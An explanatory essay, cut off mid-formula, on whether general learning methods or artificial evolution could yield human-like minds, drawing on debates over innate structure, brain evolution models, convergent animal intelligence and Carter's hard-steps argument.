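# Can machine learning and self-replicating programs produce human-like minds?

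## What the claim says and what "human-like" can mean

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire abilities from data or trial and error instead of following hand-written rules. In artificial evolution, which is modeled on biology, programs copy themselves with occasional errors, and the variants that copy themselves best become common. Both techniques are general. The same learning method can produce a chess player or a translator, and neither technique requires its user to know how a human mind works.

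Some researchers doubt that general techniques alone can produce a human-like mind. They argue that such a mind also needs the right architecture and the right selection pressures. Architecture is the structure of a learning system that is fixed before it learns (its parts, their connections and its learning rule). Selection pressures are the features of an environment that make some variants leave more copies than others. Researchers know little about either in the human case.

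### A weak reading and a strong one

This claim has a weak version and a strong version, and people can easily mistake an argument for the weak one for proof of the strong one. The weak version, which nobody disputes, is that every learner needs some architecture and some training signal. Suppose a program sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 and has to predict the next. Doubling gives 8, while adding 1, then 2, then 3 gives 7. Both rules fit the data, so a program that answers at all must already lean towards one kind of rule. Researchers call this preference among solutions that fit the data equally well an inductive bias.

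The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks), has put the point as a formula. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats in which to represent information, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* at a bare minimum, such as a rule for adjusting to reward. Marcus cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem of 1996 to show that *a* cannot be zero. No algorithm is best on every problem, so what a system makes of its experience depends partly on the algorithm it started with.

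Even the best-known opponents of built-in structure accept that some of it is necessary. Abigail See (2018), in *deep learning structure and innate priors*, reports a discussion she moderated between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Christopher Manning, who works on language. Manning called structure a "necessary good" and LeCun called it a "necessary evil". LeCun's most famous invention, the convolutional network, contains a strong inductive bias. It uses the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, so what it learns about an object in one corner also applies in the others.

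The strong reading says that a human-like mind needs a specific architecture and specific pressures, and that general training will not supply them. This does not follow from the weak reading. LeCun claimed that a similar network without the built-in constraints would work just as well but take longer to train. He also said that the brain has no innate convolutional structure, yet learns much the same edge detectors. If he is right, built-in structure saves time but is not required. A defender of the strong reading then has to show that a human-like mind is different, or that training one without the built-in structure would take too long to be feasible.

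### Gradient descent and selection

A neural network is in effect a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error. For example, suppose a network has one parameter *w* and predicts *y* as *w* times *x*, and its only training example has *x* = 2 and *y* = 6. If *w* starts at 1, the prediction is 2, which is 4 too low. If the error is the square of the difference, (2*w* − 6)², its slope at *w* = 1 is 4 × (2 − 6) = −16, so increasing *w* reduces the error. Moving *w* against the slope by 0.05 times the slope's size raises *w* to 1.8 and the prediction to 3.6. The next step raises them to 2.28 and 4.56, and after more steps *w* settles at 3. Training a language model repeats this procedure on a vast number of parameters, with mistakes in predicting text as the error. Reinforcement learning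 uses a reward score instead of a correct answer. The system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward.

Selection can work without a correct answer or a gradient to follow. Imagine a computer memory with room for 1,000 programs, each of which copies itself, with new copies overwriting old ones at random. A copying error produces one program that leaves an average of 1.1 copies for every copy that each of the others leaves. This program may die out by chance in the first few generations. If it survives and grows at its average rate, its descendants fill half the memory after about 73 generations, and all but about one of the 1,000 places after 145. Better copying spreads because space is limited, without any programmer specifying it as a goal. In another environment, a different error might have spread.

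In animals, learning happens within evolution. Evolution changes genomes over many generations, a genome guides the growth of a brain, and the brain then learns for one lifetime. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses that the animals of one generation perform many billions of learning steps, and that the products of that learning are lost when they die. Their genes pass to the next generation, but what an individual learned survives only if others have learned it from that individual.

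Researchers disagree over whether gradient descent is more like evolution or more like an animal's learning within its lifetime, and this bears on the strong reading. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* argues against the view that gradient descent corresponds to evolution. In that view, gradient descent is an "outer algorithm" that searches for an "inner algorithm", the trained model, much as evolution searched for and found the brain. Training might then discover on its own whatever structure a human-like mind needs. If gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime, something else has to play evolution's role beforehand. At present, that is mostly engineers choosing an architecture.

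### Three senses of "human-like"

People who ask whether a machine is human-like may have any of these in mind:

- human-level capability, which is doing tasks as well as people do, by whatever means;
- human-like behaviour, which is responding as people do, including their errors, biases and course of learning;
- human-like mechanism, which is producing behaviour by internal processes organised as those of human minds are.

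A system can perform at a human level without being human-like. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that solves mathematical problems correctly by methods entirely unlike human thought. A program that makes the mistakes people make may be human-like even if it scores lower.

Chess engines are a good test case because they have been stronger than any human for about two decades and websites store huge numbers of human games. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and their co-authors took positions from games on Lichess, a free chess site, and counted how often an engine chose the move the human had played. Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, matched between 33 and 41% of human moves. Chess sites weaken engines for amateurs by limiting how far ahead they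 look, but this did not make Stockfish play more like a human. The strongest versions tested were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%.

The same researchers then trained nine networks of Leela's type, one for each skill level, to predict the move a person would make instead of the best move. Each network, which they named Maia, learned from 12 million human games. The networks predicted up to 52.9% of moves correctly, and each was most accurate for players near the skill level it had trained on. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor, Maia-3, reaches 57.1% on a test where the original Maia scores 51.6%. A perfect score isn't possible because two people in the same position often choose different moves.

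So Stockfish's capability is far above human level, but it does not play like a person. Maia plays much more like a person. The first Maia predicted human moves best when it did not look ahead, and adding a search through possible continuations lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Human players do look ahead, at least in difficult positions, so Maia probably chooses many of the same moves in a different way.

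*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) gives the example of two clocks, where knowing that one is digital does not tell anyone how the other works. Cognitive scientists distinguish weak from strong equivalence, terms that Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, take from Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent when they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent when they also follow the same step-by-step procedure and build it from the same basic operations. Richardson and colleagues consider strong equivalence too strict a standard for comparing brains with computers. They would ask whether both systems go through the same kind of process, such as attempting, failing and revising, however each carries it out.

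If "human-like" means using the same procedure built from the same operations, hardly any computer program could qualify, and the strong reading is close to true by definition. If it means having the same capabilities, the strong reading is a bold prediction. A machine that did everything people can do would refute that prediction, but not the claim about mechanism. None of the three senses settles whether such a machine would have experiences.

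### Early statements of the strong reading

John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, wrote a short essay for the website Edge called *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015). He observes that humans are already machines that think like humans, and suggests that anyone who wants to build another work out the evolved programs that make up the brain. His "iron law" is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He concludes that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that adding more neurons or transistors will not produce one.

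Evolution's solution, on this account, was a bundle of many specialised programs for domains such as spatial relations, emotional expressions or contagion. These programs store information in different formats, so the brain needs ways to translate between them. It also needs rules for which program overrides which, as when Tooby was halfway up a cliff and his terror of falling conflicted with his need to reach safety. Natural selection kept these programs to the extent that they regulated behaviour in ways that produced descendants, so they did not have to solve every possible problem.

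The essay reports no experiments, and the iron law is less secure than its name suggests. The No Free Lunch theorem supports something like it, but only for performance averaged over all conceivable problems, including those with no pattern to find. The real world is full of patterns, and a single learner might exploit many of them. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* gives a nearly opposite account, in which the mind is software that a general learning mechanism builds during life, starting from a rough initial architecture and a small library of innate circuits. Both this account and Tooby's include innate structure, but they differ on how much of the information about particular domains comes from the genome and how much from learning, which is an empirical question.

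In *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, an abstract published by the Cognitive Science Society, the philosopher Oisin Deery (2020) argues that a species' survival needs are the proper measure of its intelligence and what most fundamentally shapes it. Evolutionary pressures do not shape artificial systems, so their builders would have to represent those pressures explicitly or replicate them. Deery finds it unclear how any of the main approaches to AI could do this, and concludes that nobody can currently build a system that is intelligent in anything like the way evolved animals are.

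A defender of machine learning would probably answer that training also exerts pressure, and that a well-chosen objective could be the equivalent Deery asks for. The abstract gives no test for which equivalents would be suitable. *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021), an interview, helps explain why survival needs might matter so much. The interviewee holds that each form of intelligence fits the niche its owner lives in and that human intelligence "is not general at all". If so, reproducing human intelligence would mean reproducing one particular adaptation, and a more capable system would not necessarily come closer to it.

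The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy restated the argument in late 2025 and applied it to language models. His essay *The space of minds* lists the pressures that shaped animals: self-preservation in a dangerous world, competition for status and reproduction, and a dense social life. Language models come from imitating human text, then from rewards on sets of problems, then from the approval of users. He considers this difference in pressures more important than differences in brain tissue or learning algorithm. Unlike Tooby, who thought evolution favoured a collection of specialists, Karpathy thinks it pushes animals towards general intelligence, because failing at any task can mean death. He also grants that language models are partly rooted in animal intelligence, since they learn from what humans have made. Human text may therefore pass on to them some of the effects of human evolution.

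### The main forms of the objection

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected published arguments that current methods will not lead to human-level AI, without taking a position on how good they are. The copy on the AI Impacts wiki last changed in October 2022. The arguments fall into these groups:

- Intelligence relies on prior knowledge that engineers cannot feasibly instil by training, recreate by artificial evolution or write in by hand.
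- Training to human level would take more data than anyone will be able to generate or acquire.
- Current methods cannot easily produce certain necessary capacities. The list names causal models, the systematic combination of meanings, abstract rules, hierarchical structure, transfer of lessons between tasks, and common sense.
- History counsels doubt: some tasks have stayed unsolved for decades, earlier predictions of human-level AI failed, and other sciences have needed centuries.

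Only the argument from prior knowledge, which AI Impacts attributes to Marcus, fully matches the strong reading. The argument from data is about how much data a system needs, so a more efficient learner could meet it without resembling a person. The historical arguments have weakened most over time, because one of the long-unsolved tasks on the list is open-ended question-answering, which language models now do every day. The list covers only capability, because AI Impacts deliberately left out arguments that a machine might perform at human level and still lack some internal feature of a mind.

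LeCun and other advocates of deep learning take the opposing view that general mechanisms for learning from the environment will matter most in creating advanced AI, according to the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness's announcement of the 2017 debate *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* Some researchers go further and hold that training with enough data and computation yields general capabilities, even if no one understands the architecture of the human mind or the pressures that produced it.

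## The human brain: what is known and unknown about its design and its evolution

The human brain is the only working example of the architecture that the strong reading refers to. Biologists know a good deal about its parts and how many cells it has, but much less about how it learns. They disagree about which evolutionary pressures made it so large.

### A large primate brain

Researchers usually estimate that the human brain has 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of these are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which perception, planning and language depend. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024), a review, gives both figures, but they are rough estimates. The review also lists three studies of the cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each study some people had about twice as many cortical neurons as others. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six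 billion and counting*, gives a range of 61 to 99 billion for the whole brain and argues that nobody can properly justify the current estimates.

Having many neurons is not enough for a human-like mind. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain, including the cortex, had about 6 billion, far fewer than the human cortex alone.

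The human brain has the proportions expected of a primate brain its size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, also from Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group, reports that it has the mass expected for its number of neurons and the expected volumes of grey and white matter. The ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is also normal for a primate, and some other primates have a higher ratio. The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, which *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a paper on how the human brain develops, puts at about three times the number in gorillas and orangutans.

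These findings weaken the case that the human mind depends on a design that apes lack. If the human brain is mostly an ape's brain with more neurons, then adding neurons may explain much of how the human mind evolved. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador goes further in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) and sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse brain lacks. However, cell counts don't show how the cells connect. The brain that grew larger was also already the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so the findings support scaling up a good architecture, rather than just any architecture.

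Some genetic changes found only in the human line affect how many neurons the cortex gets. Copying errors sometimes duplicate a gene, and the spare copy can take on a new role. ARHGAP11B is one such copy, found in no other living species. In 2015 Wieland Huttner's group in Dresden introduced it into mouse embryos. The cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied, and in some embryos the normally smooth cortex formed folds. In 2020 the group and Japanese colleagues did the same in marmosets, small monkeys with an almost smooth cortex, and the cortex of the fetuses grew larger and began to fold.

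NOTCH2NL is a family of such duplicates. In 2018, a group in Santa Cruz deleted these genes from human stem cells and grew the cells into small pieces of brain-like tissue. The precursor cells turned into neurons too early. Normally the genes seem to delay that step, which gives the precursors more time to multiply. Both sets of experiments fit the idea that the human brain is a scaled-up one, because the genes change the supply of neurons rather than adding a new kind of circuit. The experiments don't rule out other human genes that alter wiring or learning.

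### One learning procedure or many

Neuroscientists have long disputed whether the cortex runs one general learning procedure everywhere or many specialised ones. One argument for a single procedure is anatomical. Zador notes that the wiring of the visual cortex closely resembles that of the auditory cortex, and that many researchers suspect the whole cortex consists of copies of one basic circuit. Another argument comes from a famous experiment on newborn ferrets, in which Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes so that their signals reached the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, although they were arranged in a less orderly way than in a normal visual cortex.

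Other evidence favours specialisation. One patch of human cortex responds especially to faces, and people who lose it permanently have trouble recognising faces. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when first shown them. The cortex also varies physically. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* reports neuron counts for 18 areas of mouse cortex, and these areas fall into quantitatively different zones.

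Much of this evidence fits both positions. Two areas could follow the same learning rule and still differ in their initial connections, their cell densities and the signals they receive. Zador gives the example of the rat's sense of place. Certain cells in the hippocampus fire only when the animal is in a particular spot, and they form a map the first time a pup explores outside the nest. The tendency to form maps is innate, but the content of each map depends on where the rat has been. Researchers do not yet know the rule by which cortical connections change during learning, and they would need to know it to decide between one procedure and many.

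### What the genome can hold

The size of the human genome limits how much wiring it could describe. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 6.2 billion bits, or just under 0.8 gigabytes. Zador rounds this to 1 gigabyte.

Suppose the genome listed every connection in the brain. It would have to specify the neuron at the other end of each connection, and specifying one neuron out of 100 billion takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 36.5 bits. Zador assumes 1,000 connections per neuron, or 10¹⁴ in total.

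10¹⁴ × 36.5 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

(3.7 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (6.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 600,000

The list would be about 600,000 times longer than the genome. (Zador's "at least six orders of magnitude" slightly overstates the result of his own figures.) A genome that encoded only connections could specify about 170 million, or two for every thousand neurons. Goriely's doubts about the neuron count make little difference, because with 61 billion neurons each connection would still take almost 36 bits.

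Small animals don't face this limit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so a full list, estimated the same way, would take about 7 kilobytes. Its wiring is in fact largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. A mammal's genome has to supply rules instead of a list. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size. A learning rule can also produce a lot of structure from a short instruction. Zador's example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible.

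The argument rules out only a wiring list with little pattern. A regular structure can have a short description however many connections it contains, so the calculation doesn't establish what share of the brain's organisation is innate. This is one reason people on both sides of the debate can use it.

For Zador, it explains the form that innate structure takes. He thinks most animal behaviour is innate, since spiders hunt from birth and colts walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups fostered by another species still dig like their biological parents. He also argues that evolution favours innate behaviour. If two species perform equally well as adults, but one starts life at 98% of that level and the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive the month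 and they breed sooner. Learning is favoured only if it eventually leads to better performance, for example where each animal has to find out where the local fruit grows.

The small size of the genome may even help. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) models evolution and learning with little information passing between them. In this model, the limit guides a network towards simple circuit patterns that it can reuse in new settings. On this view, evolution has passed on a compact set of good inductive biases.

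Advocates of general learning can draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain, so nearly all the detail in an adult's neural connections must come from elsewhere, most obviously experience. This conclusion agrees with *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*.

The two conclusions are largely compatible, because the number of bits in a set of rules is a poor guide to their importance. A few megabytes could determine what a brain learns easily. The code that defines a modern neural network and its training procedure usually takes up far less than a gigabyte, so the genome has room for much more built-in structure than engineers normally provide, though far too little for a finished mind. Zador's best examples also come from animals that must survive on their own early in life, and he calls humans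 an outlier because they spend so long learning.

He ends with a version of the strong reading, arguing that what people call general intelligence is so closely fitted to human abilities that only a machine with a brain-like structure could match it. In 2019 he could support this by pointing out that neural networks did not come close to a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models now handle both far better than a four-year-old does, so he has largely lost that support, but the biology in his argument doesn't depend on that comparison.

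### Social life, food and culture

The brains of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) tripled in size over about four million years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so something must have made larger brains worth the extra energy. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

The best known is the psychologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis. Primates that live in groups must keep track of allies and rivals, and each improvement in one animal's social skill makes life harder for the others, which could start an arms race. In the 1990s Dunbar compared primate species and found that those with larger groups had a larger neocortex (the main part of the cortex in mammals) relative to the rest of the brain. *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the anthropologist Alex DeCasien's account of her own research, reports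 that his data showed no such relationship with the share of fruit in the diet.

*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) got a different result with more data. It compared more than 140 primate species, over three times as many as earlier studies, and allowed for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, but group size and other measures of social life did not predict brain size. There are at least two possible explanations for the difference between fruit and leaf eaters. Fruit is harder to find than leaves, so eating it may demand a better memory, or it may provide the energy for a larger brain that is useful for other reasons.

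Dunbar's reply relies on the second explanation. In remarks that Kwon reported in *New study*, he said that a bigger brain requires a change in diet, so diet and sociality "are not alternative explanations". He has a point, because explaining how animals supply a brain with energy leaves open what they use it for. But his reply doesn't explain why the social measures lost their predictive power in the larger sample.

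Later comparisons have not settled whether ecology or social life better explains brain size. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found consistent links between brain size and ecology in primates, especially diet, and some evidence for a link with social life. In carnivores, the best predictor was home range size. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* suggests that the answer differs between brain regions. It used the distance a species travels each day as a measure of foraging difficulty, and population density as a measure of social demands. Distance had a clear effect on the size of the whole brain and of both regions studied. Density mattered about as much as distance for the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain, but had no significant effect on the neighbouring region.

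The third candidate is culture. Humans learn most of what they need to survive from other people, including how to make tools and prepare food, and a group can accumulate more knowledge than any one person could invent. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models this idea mathematically. In this account, natural selection favoured larger brains because they could store and manage more knowledge, whether an animal worked it out alone or learned it from others. More knowledge in the population then makes a larger brain more valuable, and under a narrow range of conditions, brain size and knowledge keep increasing each other.

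Which of these hypotheses is right matters to anyone who wants to recreate the pressures that shaped the human brain. If foraging was decisive, a demanding physical environment might be enough, but if culture was, a system that evolved or trained alone would lack something essential, however good its architecture.

### A model that predicts brain size in kilograms

*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) presents a model that predicts how large a brain a given evolutionary pressure should produce, which correlations between species can't show. The model follows a population of females. Each female divides the limited energy she has at any moment between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but it lets her learn and remember skills, which she uses to get more energy.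 Genes control how she divides her energy at each age, and the model calculates which division evolves.

She meets four kinds of challenge:

- ecological ones, such as foraging alone;
- cooperative ones, in which she and a partner work together against nature;
- competition with another individual;
- competition between her group and another group.

González-Forero and Gardner tried every combination of the four proportions, which add up to 100%, and compared the resulting adults with real ones. The best match for modern humans was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. With these values the model produced a brain of about 1.28 kg, close to the real average of about 1.31 kg for women.

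These percentages are shares of the challenges that the simulated females face, not measures of how much each kind of challenge contributed to the human brain. Cooperation makes brains smaller in the model, because an individual who can rely on a partner's skills saves energy by growing less brain of her own. The best match for Neanderthals, whose brains were larger, has 80% ecological challenges and only 20% cooperative ones. Competition between individuals can produce a large brain, but with a body smaller than a human one. When competition is frequent, getting energy may become so difficult that the simulated females reproduce early instead of growing large brains.

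The match also depends on how much a young forager gains from further learning. Brains of human size evolve in the model only if she can keep improving at a good rate, rather than soon reaching strongly diminishing returns. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could make this possible, since a population with a large store of knowledge always has more to teach. Because the model does not include culture, the anthropologist Richard McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, called this connection speculative, though he praised the method. He also pointed out that some predictions are sensitive to details such as exactly how skill improves reproduction.

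The amount of skill follows from an energy calculation. With the values in González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, a kilogram of brain uses 313 megajoules a year for upkeep, half of which supports skills, and remembering one terabyte of skill costs 50 megajoules a year. A brain of 1.3 kg can then maintain

0.5 × 313 × 1.3 ÷ 50 ≈ 4 terabytes.

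The energy that memory uses is partly a guess, so this result does not measure human knowledge. The model also treats skill as a single quantity that helps an individual get food, and it includes no language, reasoning or particular brain architecture. Even a perfect fit would therefore explain the brain's size but not its organisation.

### Growth without direct selection

The 2018 model found only the end point of evolution. González-Forero later added the evolutionary path to it. In the model, natural selection never acts directly on brain size, because the chance of survival is constant and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Larger brains still evolve because genes that enlarge the brain also tend to raise the number of follicles later in life.

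In simplified form, the change in brain size over a step of evolution is proportional to

Σ *Lⱼ* × *Sⱼ*

where the sum runs over all ages *j*, *Lⱼ* is the strength of the inherited link between brain size and follicle count at age *j*, and *Sⱼ* is the gain in fitness from extra follicles at that age. If every *L* is zero, the brain doesn't evolve at all. Early in the simulated expansion, genes for a larger brain at age 20 go with fewer follicles at age 6 and with more at age 30. A challenging environment creates the link at later ages, because an investment in brain and skills during childhood pays back as energy for reproduction in adulthood.

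González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, therefore call human brain size a by-product of selection for fertility. They admit that this may be trivial in hindsight, since only follicles affect fitness in the model. The word "by-product" can mislead, because in the early stages simulated females with genes for a larger brain do leave more descendants. This advantage comes through energy and follicles, so hard foraging is still a selection pressure in the model.

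The same pressures can lead to different outcomes from different starting points. Under the conditions that produce a human-sized brain, a population of ancestors with small bodies evolves brains that shrink to nothing. An attempt to recreate this evolution would therefore need the right ancestor as well as the right pressures. Chance alone isn't enough either, since none of the million random genotypes that González-Forero generated under the same conditions developed a brain and body in the hominin range.

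It is hard to judge how far to trust the model. It has 26 parameters. Data fix 12 of them and partly fix two more, and the researchers adjusted several others until the results resembled real growth. The model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six human species and the long human childhood, which is impressive for such a simple scheme. The simulated evolutionary paths to those sizes are less convincing. *Homo heidelbergensis*, an extinct human species, reaches its full brain size hundreds of thousands of years earlier in the simulation than in the fossil record, and the simulated brain of *Homo habilis*, an earlier species, swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams. González-Forero says that his work shows why the human brain could have evolved, not why it did.

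### Why the question stays open

Some of these difficulties arise because large brains of the human kind evolved in only one lineage, so researchers can't compare independent examples or rerun the process. They can do experiments in other species. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, studied lines of guppies bred for larger or smaller brains. The lines differed by more than 15% in relative brain mass, with matching differences in neuron number. Nobody can breed humans this way, and the causes of brain growth in fish or monkeys may not be the causes in humans.

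A skull shows how much space the brain took up, and stone tools show some of what their makers could do, but thoughts and conversations leave no remains. Even the evidence on size is ambiguous, because human brains grew larger as bodies also grew, food improved, childhoods lengthened and societies became more complicated. If species with big brains live in big groups, the groups may have favoured big brains, or big brains may have made the groups possible. The effects of climate are also hard to separate. Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021), in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, compared fossils from the last million years with reconstructions of past climates. They found that temperature was a major predictor of body size, while different variables predicted brain size.

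McElreath compares the usual method of studying brain evolution to studying racing cars by correlating engine size with the car's weight and shape. A better approach would use physics to work out which combinations of these make a fast car. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose a similar approach for the brain, in which researchers build many competing models, use each to predict both growth and evolution, and keep those that fit best. This is now practical because a run of their model takes about three or four minutes instead of three or four days. So far they have only one model to compare with the data.

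### Crows and octopuses

Animals that became intelligent separately also provide evidence about which features intelligence requires. The last common ancestor of humans and crows lived over 300 million years ago, and that of humans and octopuses over 500 million years ago. As far as anyone can tell, neither ancestor was especially clever, so abilities that all three groups share probably evolved more than once. Features that one group lacks can't be necessary for those abilities.

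Crows are strong evidence that intelligence does not require a particular anatomy. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, and other members of the crow family remember where they hid food and how long ago. They do this with brains the size of a walnut or smaller and without the six-layered cortex of mammals. Their neurons are small and tightly packed, so a crow has far more of them than the size of its brain suggests. The octopus nervous system is even less like ours, with most of its roughly 500 million neurons in the arms, yet octopuses can learn to open jars and find their way through mazes.

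Crows and octopuses also evolved under different pressures. Crows live with lasting partners and often in flocks, which fits the social hypothesis, but the link Dunbar found between group size and brain size in primates does not hold for birds in general. The primatologist Richard Byrne said this had bothered him for years in The Human Evolution Blog's *From woodpeckers to apes competition drives the correlation between brain size* (2017). In birds, larger brains go with lasting pair bonds instead. Most octopuses live alone, never meet their parents and die after a year or two, so they have almost no chance to learn from one another. If octopuses can solve problems flexibly without social life or culture, neither can be necessary for that ability.

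The features the three groups share are more abstract. All have many more neurons than most of their relatives, learn quickly from experience and look for food that is hidden, varied or hard to get at. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* considers a longer list of features that may recur wherever complex brains evolve, including processing sensory input in stages, keeping wiring short and learning how to learn. A machine could have all of these too, and artificial networks already process their input in stages. The same paper treats language, imagining other times, understanding other minds and social learning as part of a gap between humans and other animals.

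Intelligence evolved separately in animals such as crows and octopuses, which is evidence that evolution can produce flexible problem-solving by several routes. Some researchers use this to argue that intelligence is easy to evolve. We can learn much less from these animals about human intelligence, because none of them has a language with grammar or a body of knowledge that grows over hundreds of generations. Without a second case to compare with humans, it is hard to tell what those abilities require.

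## What it would take to repeat human evolution in a computer

Natural selection produced the human brain without anyone understanding its architecture or choosing the pressures that shaped it. If an unguided process could do this, engineers might be able to do it too, by running a similar process on computers or finding a shorter one. Whether this answers the strong reading depends on how much evolution depended on luck, how much computation repeating it would take, and whether engineers need to repeat it at all.

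### Two versions of the argument

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Long before people built aeroplanes, birds, bats and insects showed that heavy objects could fly, and animals likewise show that intelligence is possible. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments that start from this idea.

The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution found a workable design for intelligence, so such designs can't be too hard to find, and engineers will probably find one too, by whatever method. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to run an artificial evolution with as much searching power as the natural one, and that such a run would produce human-level intelligence.

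The argument from evolutionary algorithms would work even if nobody ever understood the mind. The argument from problem difficulty depends on engineers being good enough at finding designs, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for this must come from outside evolution. Both arguments are about human-level capability, so neither implies that a machine would behave or work as people do. Both also assume that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

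### Why our own existence proves little

That assumption is harder to defend than it looks. Everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where human-level intelligence evolved, whether it evolves on nearly every planet that has life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. If the lower figure is right, a faithful rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly not produce such intelligence.

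Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of all existing observers. You were certain to be in one of these rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the odds are now 100 to 1 for heads. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers. This favours tails by 100 to 1, which cancels the effect of the room number and leaves the odds even.

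The self-indication assumption strongly supports the idea that intelligence evolves easily. A universe where it does contains about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so the assumption multiplies the odds that we live in such a universe by that amount, and no realistic biological evidence could outweigh that factor. Many people will distrust a rule that settles a biological question with almost no biological evidence. Anyone who follows the rule and gives even the slightest credence to an infinite number of observers like us must also be certain that they exist.

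Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that humans evolved isn't evidence that intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so we have to look at the rest of the evolutionary record. Our own ancestors must have passed every necessary hurdle, or we wouldn't be here to ask, but this selection effect doesn't apply to other lineages. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved their intelligence separately, which therefore suggests that good memory and tool use aren't extraordinarily hard to evolve once animals have simple nervous systems.

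This evidence has gaps. The common ancestor of all these animals may already have had some improbable feature that made intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which an early common ancestor already had. A crow's way of thinking may also not extend to human level, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to other tasks. And no second lineage has reached human-level intelligence, although this may be because the first species with technology prevents others from reaching it.

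### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time humans took to appear on Earth was within a factor of about two of the Sun's total lifespan. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution to the lifespan of a star, so intelligence could typically take far less time to evolve, or far more. If it typically took far less, Carter argued, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. He concluded that it typically takes far more and that we are a rare early success.

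Carter explained the rarity by "hard steps", changes that were essential for humans to evolve but would each normally take longer than the time available. Suppose there are *n* of them, they must happen in order, and each has a small, constant chance of happening in any given period. The chance of completing them all within time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that complete them within their habitable period *T*, the share that finish by time *t* is

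(*t* / *T*)ⁿ

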